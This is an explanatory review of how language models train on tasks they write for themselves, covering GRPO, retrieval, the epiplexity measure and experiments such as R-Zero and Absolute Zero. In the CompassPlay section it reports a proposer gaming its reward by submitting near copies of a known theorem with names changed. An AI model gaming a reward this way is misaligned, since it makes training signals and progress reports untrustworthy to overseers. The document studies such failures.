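# Whether retrieval can keep a language model supplied with new things to learn when it trains on its own tasks

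## Training a language model on tasks it writes for itself

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting text that people wrote. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, something checks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of answers that earned a reward more probable. This requires a supply of problems with checkable answers, which people have mostly had to write. In a self-generated task loop, also called self-play or self-evolution, the model instead writes new tasks in each round, answers them, often grades the answers too, and learns from the result.

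Training a language model on tasks it writes for itself is attractive partly because it costs less and partly because the tasks can match the model's ability. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a fixed set of problems becomes unstable if they are too advanced for the model and brings no further gain once they are too simple. A model that writes its own tasks could in principle keep making them harder as it improves, but in practice this kind of training tends to stall after a few rounds. One proposed remedy is retrieval, which lets the model write tasks from outside documents instead of from its own parameters alone. It is an open question whether retrieval is enough or whether the search system must also keep learning.

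### One round of the loop

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three roles in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier supplies the training signal. One model can fill all three roles under different prompts. The verifier can also be a program. *CompassPlay* (2026), a method for rewarding proposers, checks coding tasks with a Python interpreter and theorems with the compiler of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Other systems compare the solver's answer with a stored one or use a model as a judge.

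*Survive or Collapse* (2026) analyses a type of coding loop in which a proposer writes a short program and an input for it, for example a program that adds the two largest numbers in a list, and the list 4, 9, 2. The computer runs the program. If the run succeeds, its output, 13, becomes the reference answer, so the proposer doesn't have to work out the answer. The solver receives the program and the input and must work out the output without running any code. It makes several attempts, commonly eight, which differ because of random sampling. The verifier gives each attempt 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The task's pass rate is the share of attempts that are correct, so five correct attempts out of eight give a pass rate of 62.5%.

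The solver is rewarded for correct answers, and the proposer is rewarded based on how difficult its tasks are for the solver. Designs differ in how they score difficulty. According to *CompassPlay*, a common rule sets the proposer's reward at 1 minus the pass rate for any task that the solver gets right sometimes but not always, so the reward is highest for tasks the solver almost always fails. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward that peaks when half the attempts succeed. A task solved once in eight tries earns 0.875 under the first rule and about 0.37 under the second, so the two rules push a proposer toward rather different tasks.

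The order of the updates also varies. SPICE updates both roles together, on shared parameters. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long multi-step tasks, alternates between them. While the proposer learns, the solver stays frozen, and its eight attempts are used only to estimate the pass rate. The solver then learns from fresh attempts. The proposer gets no reward for malformed tasks, and the solver never trains on them. The solver is slightly better at the start of the next round, so some of the old tasks have become easy and the proposer has to find others.

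### What a group of eight attempts teaches

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant of it. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, whose developers sampled 64 attempts per question. An older standard method trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that this network is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces it with the average of the group. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

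$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage makes that attempt's text more probable in future, a negative one less.

Suppose three of the eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Some variants, including SPICE, skip the division, which gives +0.625 and −0.375. Either way, each attempt is scored relative to the model's other attempts at the same task.

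If all eight attempts are right, every reward is 1, the average is 1, and every advantage is zero. If all eight are wrong, the rewards and the average are 0, so every advantage is again zero. (The spread is also zero in both cases, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero.) No attempt becomes more or less probable, so the loop has used compute on eight attempts without the model learning from them.

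Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove something sharper. For right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on one task equals the spread $\sigma$ multiplied by a contrast between the correct and the incorrect attempts. The number that looks like a mere normaliser in the denominator turns out to set the size of the lesson. With $k$ correct attempts in a group of $G$ it is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which for groups of eight gives:

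| Correct out of eight | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Multiplier on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous, meaning all succeed or all fail, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that is under 1% when $p$ is one half and 66% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and found that 44% of the problems would yield no update at a group size of eight. Larger groups help only up to a point, because the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never in 64 recorded attempts. *DRIFT* (2026) uses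 the same arithmetic to set a range of acceptable pass rates, requiring that at least 80% of groups be mixed. For groups of eight, that admits pass rates from roughly 18% to 82%, so "middling difficulty" covers a wide range.

Successful training makes the problem worse. In the training runs for *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the share of problems that the model always solved kept rising. The system therefore drew extra problems and, before each update, discarded those that the model's attempts all solved or all failed. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points. The method requires a stock of problems that still includes some the model solves on only some attempts. In a self-generated loop, that stock is limited to what the proposer can write.

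A task with a middling pass rate may also not be worth training on. In a coding loop, *CompassPlay* changed only the proposer's reward. Instead of rewarding difficulty, it rewarded tasks whose training step pointed in the same direction as a step on 32 reference mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and 2.7 higher on mathematics than with the difficulty reward. Each method had three runs, and the mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as the gap, so the coding result is more reliable. A single control run that never trained the proposer's side reached 48.0% on mathematics, against 47.7% with the difficulty reward. On coding, the difficulty reward scored about two points higher than the control. Rewarding difficulty therefore seems to help with the kind of task the loop already trains on, but there is little sign here that the benefit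 carries over to other kinds.

### Retrieval, and the two places where it enters

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model while it works. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard arrangement, in which a search component finds evidence in a collection of documents and passes it to the model to use in its answer. Developers can update the documents without retraining the model.

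Suppose the question is "When did the railway bridge over the Tay that collapsed in 1879 first open?", to which the answer is 1878. The retriever scores passages from a collection of documents, called the corpus, against the question. The corpus here is perhaps an encyclopedia. The retriever may match words, which works well for a name like "Tay" but can miss a passage that describes the collapse in other words. Or it may convert the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. The second method handles paraphrase, and it is fast because the system computes the passages' embeddings once, in advance. But it is rather crude, and will place a passage about the replacement bridge, which opened in 1887, very close to this question.

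A reranker sorts out such near misses, typically by processing the question and one passage together and scoring the pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is much more accurate but slower, and that none of it can be computed beforehand, so it suits a shortlist of 20 to 100 candidates. In the typical setup described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the retriever returns 50 documents and the reranker keeps the best three or five. In the Tay example, the retriever only has to include the 1878 passage somewhere among the 50, and the reranker then has to place it above the passage about 1887.

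A system can also search a memory that it fills from its own experience. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), earlier designs store comments on failed trials, lessons from successes and failures, and reusable workflows. An agent that once answered 1887 might note that two railway bridges have crossed the Tay and that the date of collapse identifies the first. Such notes can become outdated or contradict one another, and they are hard to check when there are many of them.

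Developers can train each of these components or leave it as it is. Training a retriever or reranker requires relevance signals, which are scores for how useful a passage was for a given query. In a self-generated loop, those scores would have to come from the loop itself, for instance from whether the solver answered correctly after reading the passage. That signal is coarse because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a reward computed only from the final answer cannot show which of several searches helped.

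Retrieval can supply the proposer with a passage to write a task from. Given the passage on the first Tay bridge, for example, the proposer writes a question and takes the reference answer from the text. SPICE works this way and withholds the passage from the solver, so the proposer can write a question that is hard for the solver even though both roles run on the same parameters. Retrieval here can be as simple as picking passages at random, as SPICE does. The solver can also retrieve evidence if it gets a search tool along with the question. *SCOPE* (2026), a loop for open-ended tasks, uses retrieval for both roles. Its proposer and judge have the source document, while the solver gets only the task and must search for the information it needs.

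A weak retriever affects the proposer and the solver differently. The passages it returns limit what the proposer can write tasks about. If it never returns the passage the solver needs, all eight attempts can fail, which produces the same grades as a question beyond the model's reasoning. The update is zero in both cases, but the first calls for a better retriever and the second for an easier question.

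### Three things that may run out

When people say that a loop has run out of material, they may mean any of three shortages.

The training loop may lack new facts. A corpus contains a finite amount of information, and after enough questions about the Tay Bridge, the solver has learned that it opened in 1878. Without a corpus, the loop can use only the information already in the model's parameters.

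A proposer may also use new facts without writing new kinds of task. If it asked for the opening date of one bridge after another, a million fresh passages would yield a million date questions, each with a new fact. It could also write new kinds of task without new facts, by reusing a passage to ask for a comparison of two explanations of a bridge's collapse, or reusing a program to ask for the input that produces a given output. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that familiar patterns in new contexts bring limited gains, and that new kinds of task provide more learnable information, meaning structure that a model of limited size can extract and reuse.

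Tasks at the right difficulty can also run out when pass rates drift toward 0% or 100%. New documents do not necessarily fix this, because obscure ones may produce questions that the model gets wrong on all eight attempts.

These shortages can occur separately, and a theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay* shows one such case. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and its reward rose when training on its new conjecture would push the solver in the same direction as training on the old proof. The easiest way to collect that reward was to copy. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for reward were near copies of the theorem the proposer had been shown, many with only the names changed. Yet a conjecture was eligible only if the solver proved it in some attempts and failed in others. The loop still had tasks of usable difficulty and almost nothing new in them,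 and someone watching only the pass rates would have missed it. (Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.)

Retrieval most obviously helps by supplying missing facts. It may also supply new kinds of task at a difficulty that rises with the solver's ability, but this depends on how the loop chooses its documents and whether that choice changes as the solver improves. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a fixed corpus is not enough, and that the retriever, reranker and memory should also learn from signals the loop produces. Researchers can test that claim by freezing one of these parts, letting the rest learn, and recording when progress stops.

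## The argument that a fixed corpus leaves the training material static

In a position paper for ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues argue that loops in which a model trains on its own tasks stall because each round adds data without adding anything new for the model to learn. They think a loop lasts only if the learnable information in its training data rises from round to round. Rewards and pass rates can fail to show whether this is happening, because the model proposing the tasks may keep making them harder while their structure stays much the same.

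They ask for three things. First, writing and checking tasks should be easier than solving them, so that a weak proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The solver's gains must then pass back to the proposer and verifier. Second, the model's capacity should grow, in parameters or in the computation it uses for each answer. Third, the loop should search for outside material that suits what the solver can currently do, instead of taking whatever a fixed collection or search method supplies. All of this depends on what "learnable information" means.

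### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) supply the definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Imagine compressing a dataset $X$ into as few bits as possible. One way is to store a program $P$ that predicts the data, plus enough extra bits to pin down what actually occurred. The program takes up $|P|$ bits. If it gives an item a probability of one half, that item costs one further bit, and at a probability of one eighth it costs three. The best program makes the total as small as possible:

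$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains only programs that run within a time limit $T$. Epiplexity, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the length of the best such program, $P^*$. Bounded entropy, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the expected number of bits needed to specify what that program fails to predict.

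A million alternating zeros and ones have almost no epiplexity or entropy, because a tiny program predicts them perfectly. A million coin tosses also need only a tiny program ("both sides are equally likely"), so their epiplexity is close to zero, but they have a million bits of entropy. English text needs a long program that contains grammar and a good deal of knowledge, and even then it remains partly unpredictable.

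The time limit matters because some data has a simple origin that nobody can find in practice. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so someone with unlimited time could recover it from its output and compress that output to almost nothing. But no efficient program can predict the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer with realistic computing power.

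Liu and colleagues also limit the number of parameters and write the measure as $S_{C,T}(X)$, where $C$ is parameter capacity and $T$ is the computation available when the model answers. The same tasks can then have structure for a strong model but be noise to a weak one. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use this in *Position*, the slides for their conference talk, to explain why proposers often aim for a 50% pass rate: the solver finds no new structure in tasks that are too easy and only noise in tasks that are too hard.

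### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and estimate how much it absorbed. They record the network's loss on each item, which is the number of bits it needs to encode that item, just before it trains on it. Then they subtract the finished network's loss on the same item:

$$\hat{S} = \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

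$Z_i$ is an item, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that item, and $P_M$ is the finished network. $\hat{S}$ is the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

Suppose there are eight items, each one of four symbols, so that a network with no idea what comes next needs 2 bits per item. The losses might go like this:

| Data | Loss on each item at first reading (bits) | Total | Finished network's total | Estimated epiplexity |
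|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same symbol every time | 2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Symbols drawn at random | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| A complicated pattern with some noise | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 10.4 | 4 | 6.4 |

The network quickly learns the repeated symbol and learns nothing from the random symbols. The complicated pattern has the largest area because the loss on it keeps falling throughout training.

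Finzi and colleagues found all three behaviours in data from very similar programs. They used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The loss fell to its floor almost at once under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and never fell under rule 30. It fell slowly and kept falling under rule 54, which produces structures that move and collide. The rules are equally simple to state, but only rule 54 generated much epiplexity.

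Epiplexity can increase through computation alone, because a model with limited computing time hasn't already worked out the result. In classical information theory, by contrast, processing data cannot add information to it, which would seem to rule out a model learning anything from tasks it wrote itself. Liu and colleagues use the increase in epiplexity to explain why training loops with no outside text make progress at first.

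Finzi and colleagues say this estimate isn't rigorous. It is usually several times larger than a stricter version that takes two to ten times as long to compute, though the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order. It also assumes that the network trains on each item once. If the network trained on the eight random symbols repeatedly until it memorised them, its final loss would be 0 and the formula would give 16 bits, more than for the real pattern. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) left smaller text collections out of one analysis for this reason in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

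Liu and colleagues trained repeatedly on small datasets, for up to 20 passes. To guard against memorisation, they held back a tenth of the data. After each pass, they added the estimated epiplexity per token (a word or piece of a word) to the loss per token on the held-back data, and they kept the estimate from the pass where this sum was smallest. Memorising raises the epiplexity estimate without lowering the held-back loss, so this method should select a pass from before memorisation dominates. However, the reported figure then depends on which pass is selected.

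Requiring the amount of new structure to rise every round also seems stricter than lasting progress needs, since a loop that supplied the same positive amount each round would presumably keep teaching the model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses a less demanding test that scores each round against the previous round of the same loop. Once there is no further gain over the previous round, more training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce its own outputs.

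### Tasks written from a document

When a proposer writes from a retrieved document, the loop trains on the tasks and answers, and the document serves only as context. Liu and colleagues therefore use a conditional version of the measure. For a document $d$ and the material $Y$ that the loop writes from it, they look for the program that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(Y \mid d)}\right]$$

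and the length of that program is the conditional epiplexity $S_{C,T}(Y \mid d)$. The program gets the document for free, so facts stated in the document don't count as things to learn. What counts is the skill of turning the document into the right answer.

A short program can find when the first Tay bridge opened by looking for the date next to "opened" in the passage, and the same program will work for ten thousand other bridges. To judge which of two explanations of the collapse fits the evidence better, a program must be able to weigh evidence, even though the passage hasn't changed. Conditional epiplexity can therefore measure, at least in principle, the difference between new facts and new kinds of task.

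Liu and colleagues argue that the useful properties of epiplexity carry over to the conditional version, but they don't estimate it in an experiment. The conditional version also fits some loops better than others. In SPICE, which they cite as practical support, the solver doesn't see the passage and must recall 1878 or reconstruct it from other knowledge. Conditional epiplexity treats the document as given, so it leaves out this part of the problem.

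### Where the context comes from

Liu and colleagues divide existing systems into three groups. In one, the systems use no outside data, so the proposer can draw only on the model's parameters and keeps producing the kinds of task it can already write.

Other methods, including SPICE, sample from a fixed corpus. Liu and colleagues write that this approach "reduces to finetuning on the corpus", or further training on a set collection of examples, and that it keeps the proposer and verifier from catching up with the solver as it improves.

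The remaining systems retrieve outside context the same way in every round, so the solver gets the same range of contexts throughout training. According to Liu and colleagues, many of these are too hard for it to learn much from early on. Later they become routine and contain no structure it hasn't already learned.

The two systems that Liu and colleagues cite for this argument don't show it happening, although it sounds plausible. *SimRAG* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted language models to medicine, science and computing with an off-the-shelf retriever. The model wrote questions from specialist documents, kept those whose answers appeared among the retriever's top results, and trained on them once. It beat the comparison systems by 1.2% to 8.6%. Because the model wrote questions in only one round, there was no later stage at which the contexts could have become routine.

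In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did run several rounds, each with 8,000 fresh questions, but the questions came from existing sets rather than a proposer. The model answered them with live web search. Over three iterations, average accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1% to 76.2% on the four benchmarks that supplied the training questions, and from 51.5% to 53.6% to 53.7% on three others. Scores on those three may be levelling off, though three data points are too few to tell. The experiment didn't track whether the search results suited the model's ability, so the claim that training material is too hard early and routine later is best read as a prediction.

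*StudyBench* (2026) offers more direct evidence that loops stop improving. It tests whether five self-improvement methods can turn textbook material into ability on olympiad problems. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, all five levelled off or never improved much. The strongest recovered only 7% of the available improvement on one measure. In each of three runs, another method improved sharply early on and then stayed flat, with 54 of its 62.5 hours of computing left. Two methods peaked and then declined. Running the same loops for longer evidently doesn't help, but the methods differ in many ways, and these results don't isolate the fixed text as the cause.

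### Does a fixed corpus mean a fixed supply of tasks?

Liu and colleagues say that sampling from a fixed corpus reduces to finetuning on it. But in their discussion of conditional epiplexity, they say that even with a static document, the proposer and verifier can keep producing questions that demand richer and richer reasoning. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if one document can support such questions, a whole corpus surely can too.

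Taken literally, the claim about finetuning conflicts with their own account. Finetuning on a corpus means learning to predict its text, but they say that a loop using documents as context trains on the tasks instead. So the claim must mean something looser, such as that the loop can't go beyond what the corpus contains.

It helps to write down what determines the tasks in round $t$:

$$p_t(\text{task}) = \sum_d q_t(d)\,\pi_t(\text{task} \mid d)$$

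Here $q_t(d)$ is how often document $d$ comes up, and $\pi_t(\text{task} \mid d)$ is how likely the proposer is to write a given task from it. A fixed corpus limits which documents can come up, and drawing them at random in the same way each time fixes how often each one does. Neither fixes $\pi_t$, because the proposer is also being trained. The training distribution becomes static only if the proposer's behavior also stops changing. In a static distribution, the range of tasks no longer changes as the solver improves.

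Both statements can then be true under different conditions. A corpus goes stale if the proposer keeps asking the same kinds of question about documents drawn in the same way, but it can keep supplying learnable structure if the proposer finds new kinds of question that the solver can learn from and the verifier can still grade. Liu and colleagues point out that rewarding difficulty doesn't by itself produce new kinds of task, which is a reason to expect staleness. However, that is an objection to the proposer's reward, and it would apply equally to a corpus that grew every day.

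Finzi and colleagues showed that the direction of a task can matter a great deal. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which follows from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that led there. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. Models trained that way did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

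Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give better grounds for the pessimistic reading. They use Shannon's classical measure of information, which puts no limit on the observer's computing power. Let $X$ be the truth about the task, $Z_t$ the model after round $t$, and $E$ any signal from outside the model, such as a document collection or a program that checks answers. They show that

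$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; E \mid Z_t)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The last term is what the outside signal adds to what the model already holds. If the signal is a fixed corpus, this term shrinks as the model absorbs the text. With no outside signal it is zero from the start.

The argument is right about facts, since asking more questions about a passage can't reveal a date that neither the passage nor the model contains. But Shannon's measure of information treats everything that follows from a text as already known to whoever has the text, however much computation it takes to work out. A real model has to do that computation, which takes a lot of work, and epiplexity is meant to measure the structure it learns in the process. A model can therefore keep learning from a fixed corpus long after it has learned all the facts there.

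A weaker form of the argument, about efficiency, still holds. Suppose the solver has mastered nearly everything the proposer asks about ordinary passages, so that only one passage in twenty still yields a useful task. Then 95% of random draws are wasted, and the loop becomes slow even though the material hasn't run out. Choosing passages better would help, and a retriever could be trained to do that. A simple filter that skips mastered passages might also help, as might a proposer that learns to ask harder questions about them.

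Li and colleagues also disagree with Liu and colleagues about the verifier. Liu and colleagues want the verifier to improve along with the solver, and retrieval to learn from its checks. Li and colleagues argue that an outside signal helps only while it stays independent of the model. They repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, without any reference standard. It became harsher at every iteration until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers hadn't changed. A retriever that learns from a judge whose standards drift could presumably drift too.

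### Two experiments on coding tasks

Liu and colleagues ran two small experiments without retrieval or documents. Both use the coding loop of Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play system with three types of task. In deduction, the solver gets a program and an input and must give the output. In abduction, it gets a program and an output and must find an input that produces that output. In induction, it gets several input-output pairs and must write the program.

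In the first experiment, three models proposed tasks: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and the newer Qwen3-4B (the final number is the size in billions of parameters). Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on these tasks and estimated the tasks' epiplexity. Tasks from Qwen3-4B, which they count as the strongest proposer although it is the smallest, had the highest epiplexity, and tasks from Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest. Induction tasks had much higher epiplexity than the other two types. This supports the idea that the kind of task matters. The outside material did not change, so the result if anything favours the optimistic view of a fixed corpus.

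As the solver grew larger, epiplexity rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues think the largest models memorised the tasks instead of learning their structure. Another possibility is that a large pretrained model already predicts simple Python programs so well that it has little left to learn from them. Liu and colleagues started from pretrained models, whereas Finzi and colleagues start from untrained networks. Finzi and colleagues also saw epiplexity rise and then drop with more computing power, in a test on rule 54, but there the drop probably came when the model had enough computation to learn the short exact rule and apply it step by step. A fall in epiplexity can therefore accompany a better understanding of the data, which makes it an unreliable warning sign.

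The second experiment followed a Qwen2.5-3B model through nine rounds of self-play. These are the estimates, in thousands of bits:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
| Abduction | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
| Deduction | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

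Over the same rounds, the solver's reward rose on all three task types, including from 0.15 to 0.94 on abduction. Liu and colleagues conclude that a loop's rewards can look healthy while its learnable information fluctuates. They say that rewards rose generally, but the proposer's reward on abduction fell from −0.15 to −0.46. They also report that the solver's ability declined and the proposer's tasks collapsed into a few patterns. The rewards can't confirm the decline in ability, because they come from tasks that the loop wrote for itself.

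Within each row, though, the numbers jump between a low level and one three to six times higher, with hardly anything in between. Real changes in the tasks would more likely produce a spread of values. The estimate comes from whichever training pass gives the smallest total, so if two passes nearly tie, a tiny difference in the data could switch the result from one level to the other. This explanation is only a guess, but knowing which pass was used in each round would settle it. Until then, the table is weak evidence that the content of the tasks fluctuated so much. The ranking of task types isn't stable here either. Deduction has about twice the epiplexity of induction in rounds 1, 2 and 8.

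Su and colleagues, who include two of the originators of epiplexity, later tested whether deliberately raising it improves a model. One copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote text, and a second copy trained on it. The writer received a reward when the learner's loss fell across everything written so far. After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, the learner averaged 76.7 points, against 73.9 for GPT-2 without the synthetic text. But a learner trained on text from a writer that never changed reached 76.0, so most of the benefit at this scale came without any adaptation by the writer. Su and colleagues note that the differences between the versions are small compared with the variation between runs.

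Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their plan for using the solver's gains to improve the proposer and verifier currently works only where answers are easy to check. They say that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated. They add that it can't replace measures of accuracy, since a model may learn structure that is no use for the task. They also regard the active search for outside material as a major unsolved problem, because the model would have to recognise what it doesn't know and turn that into a query.

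## Loops with no outside text: R-Zero, Absolute Zero and the data gate experiments

Some self-generated training loops use no documents, so neither a corpus nor a retriever can cause them to stall. Two early designs, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, differ mainly in how they check answers. Later experiments on the Absolute Zero design show that a loop can fail because bad tasks get into training or because hardly any usable ones do.

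### Answers decided by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a proposer (called the Challenger in the paper) and a solver, and trains them in turn. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen. It then writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the reference answer. If three to seven of the ten answers match it, the question goes into the training set. The solver trains on this set for 15 steps before the next round.

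The proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. Here $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. Before the penalty, a question with five matching answers out of ten earns 1, one with eight earns 0.4, and one with ten earns nothing. Although $p$ takes the place of a pass rate, it measures only how far the solver agrees with itself.

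A similar loop, described in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), can reward wrong answers. The paper prints an arithmetic problem that the proposer wrote after 20 training steps: 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, cut this to 3, and answered 235 instead of 235.69. If most attempts cut the fraction in the same way, 235 becomes the reference answer and the accurate attempts earn no reward. Chen and colleagues warn that such a loop cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

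Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero on three sizes of Qwen3 model. They measured the average score on mathematics benchmarks, and used Google's Gemini to check what percentage of the reference answers were right:

| Solver training steps | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Score, 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
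| Score, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Right reference answers, 0.6 billion | | 70.6 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| Right reference answers, 1.7 billion | | 69.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 45.2 |
| Right reference answers, 4 billion | | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model eventually got worse. In a separate check of the largest model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of the reference answers was 79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds. The two judges' figures differ by 8 to 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both fell steeply. The questions also got harder. The solver from the end of the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's.

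Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong reference answers fully explain the decline, because the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its reference answers were right. The table supports them, since the accuracy of the reference answers fell along nearly the same path at all three sizes, yet the smallest model peaked after one round and the largest after three. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its biases. They didn't measure this directly, but removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.3 points, so variety seems to matter.

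### Answers decided by running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the vote by using programming tasks. One model plays both roles and works on the three types of task described earlier: finding a program's output, its input, or the program itself. The loop begins with a single program that returns whatever it receives. Python runs each new program twice, and the loop rejects any that crash, use certain risky packages or give two different outputs. When the solver has to write a program, it sees only half of the input-output pairs, and the verifier tests the program on the rest.

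The loop also stores every valid task. It shows the proposer a few past tasks at random and prompts it to propose something different. If a round produces too few valid tasks, the loop fills the gap with stored ones.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on code. Larger models gained more. On tests close to the training tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving, so greater capacity delayed the stall, as it did with R-Zero.

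Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the design from a 7-billion-parameter model. The full version averaged 46.8 on coding and mathematics. The model averaged 45.4 without training for the proposer role, 43.8 when the proposer saw no past tasks, and 43.3 when output prediction was the only task type. Showing the proposer past tasks and using a range of task types therefore mattered more than training the proposer. This fits Liu and colleagues' emphasis on new kinds of task, but here the variety came without outside text.

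### Seven versions of one loop

In Absolute Zero, running the code both filters the tasks and grades the answers. *Survive or Collapse* separates these two functions, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and only the output-prediction task. A data gate controls which proposed tasks enter training. When the gate is on, a task's program must run successfully and give the same output twice. When it is off, every proposal in a readable format enters training.

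The solver's reward comes in two forms. A grounded reward compares each answer with the output Python produced. A self-consistency reward is the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If ten attempts give 13 and six give 11, each 13 earns 0.625 and each 11 earns 0.375, whatever the program prints. The proposer always earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate, but that pass rate can be measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer stated.

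The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators. Every valid expression in it produces exactly one whole number, and the model has never seen the language before. These are the final accuracies:

| Gate | Standard for the proposer's reward | Standard for the solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
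| On | True output | Self-consistency | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's stated output | Self-consistency | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's stated output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Self-consistency | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's stated output | Self-consistency | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

The solver learned Python almost as well from agreement among its own answers as from the true outputs when the gate was on. Without the gate, every Python run ended far below where it started.

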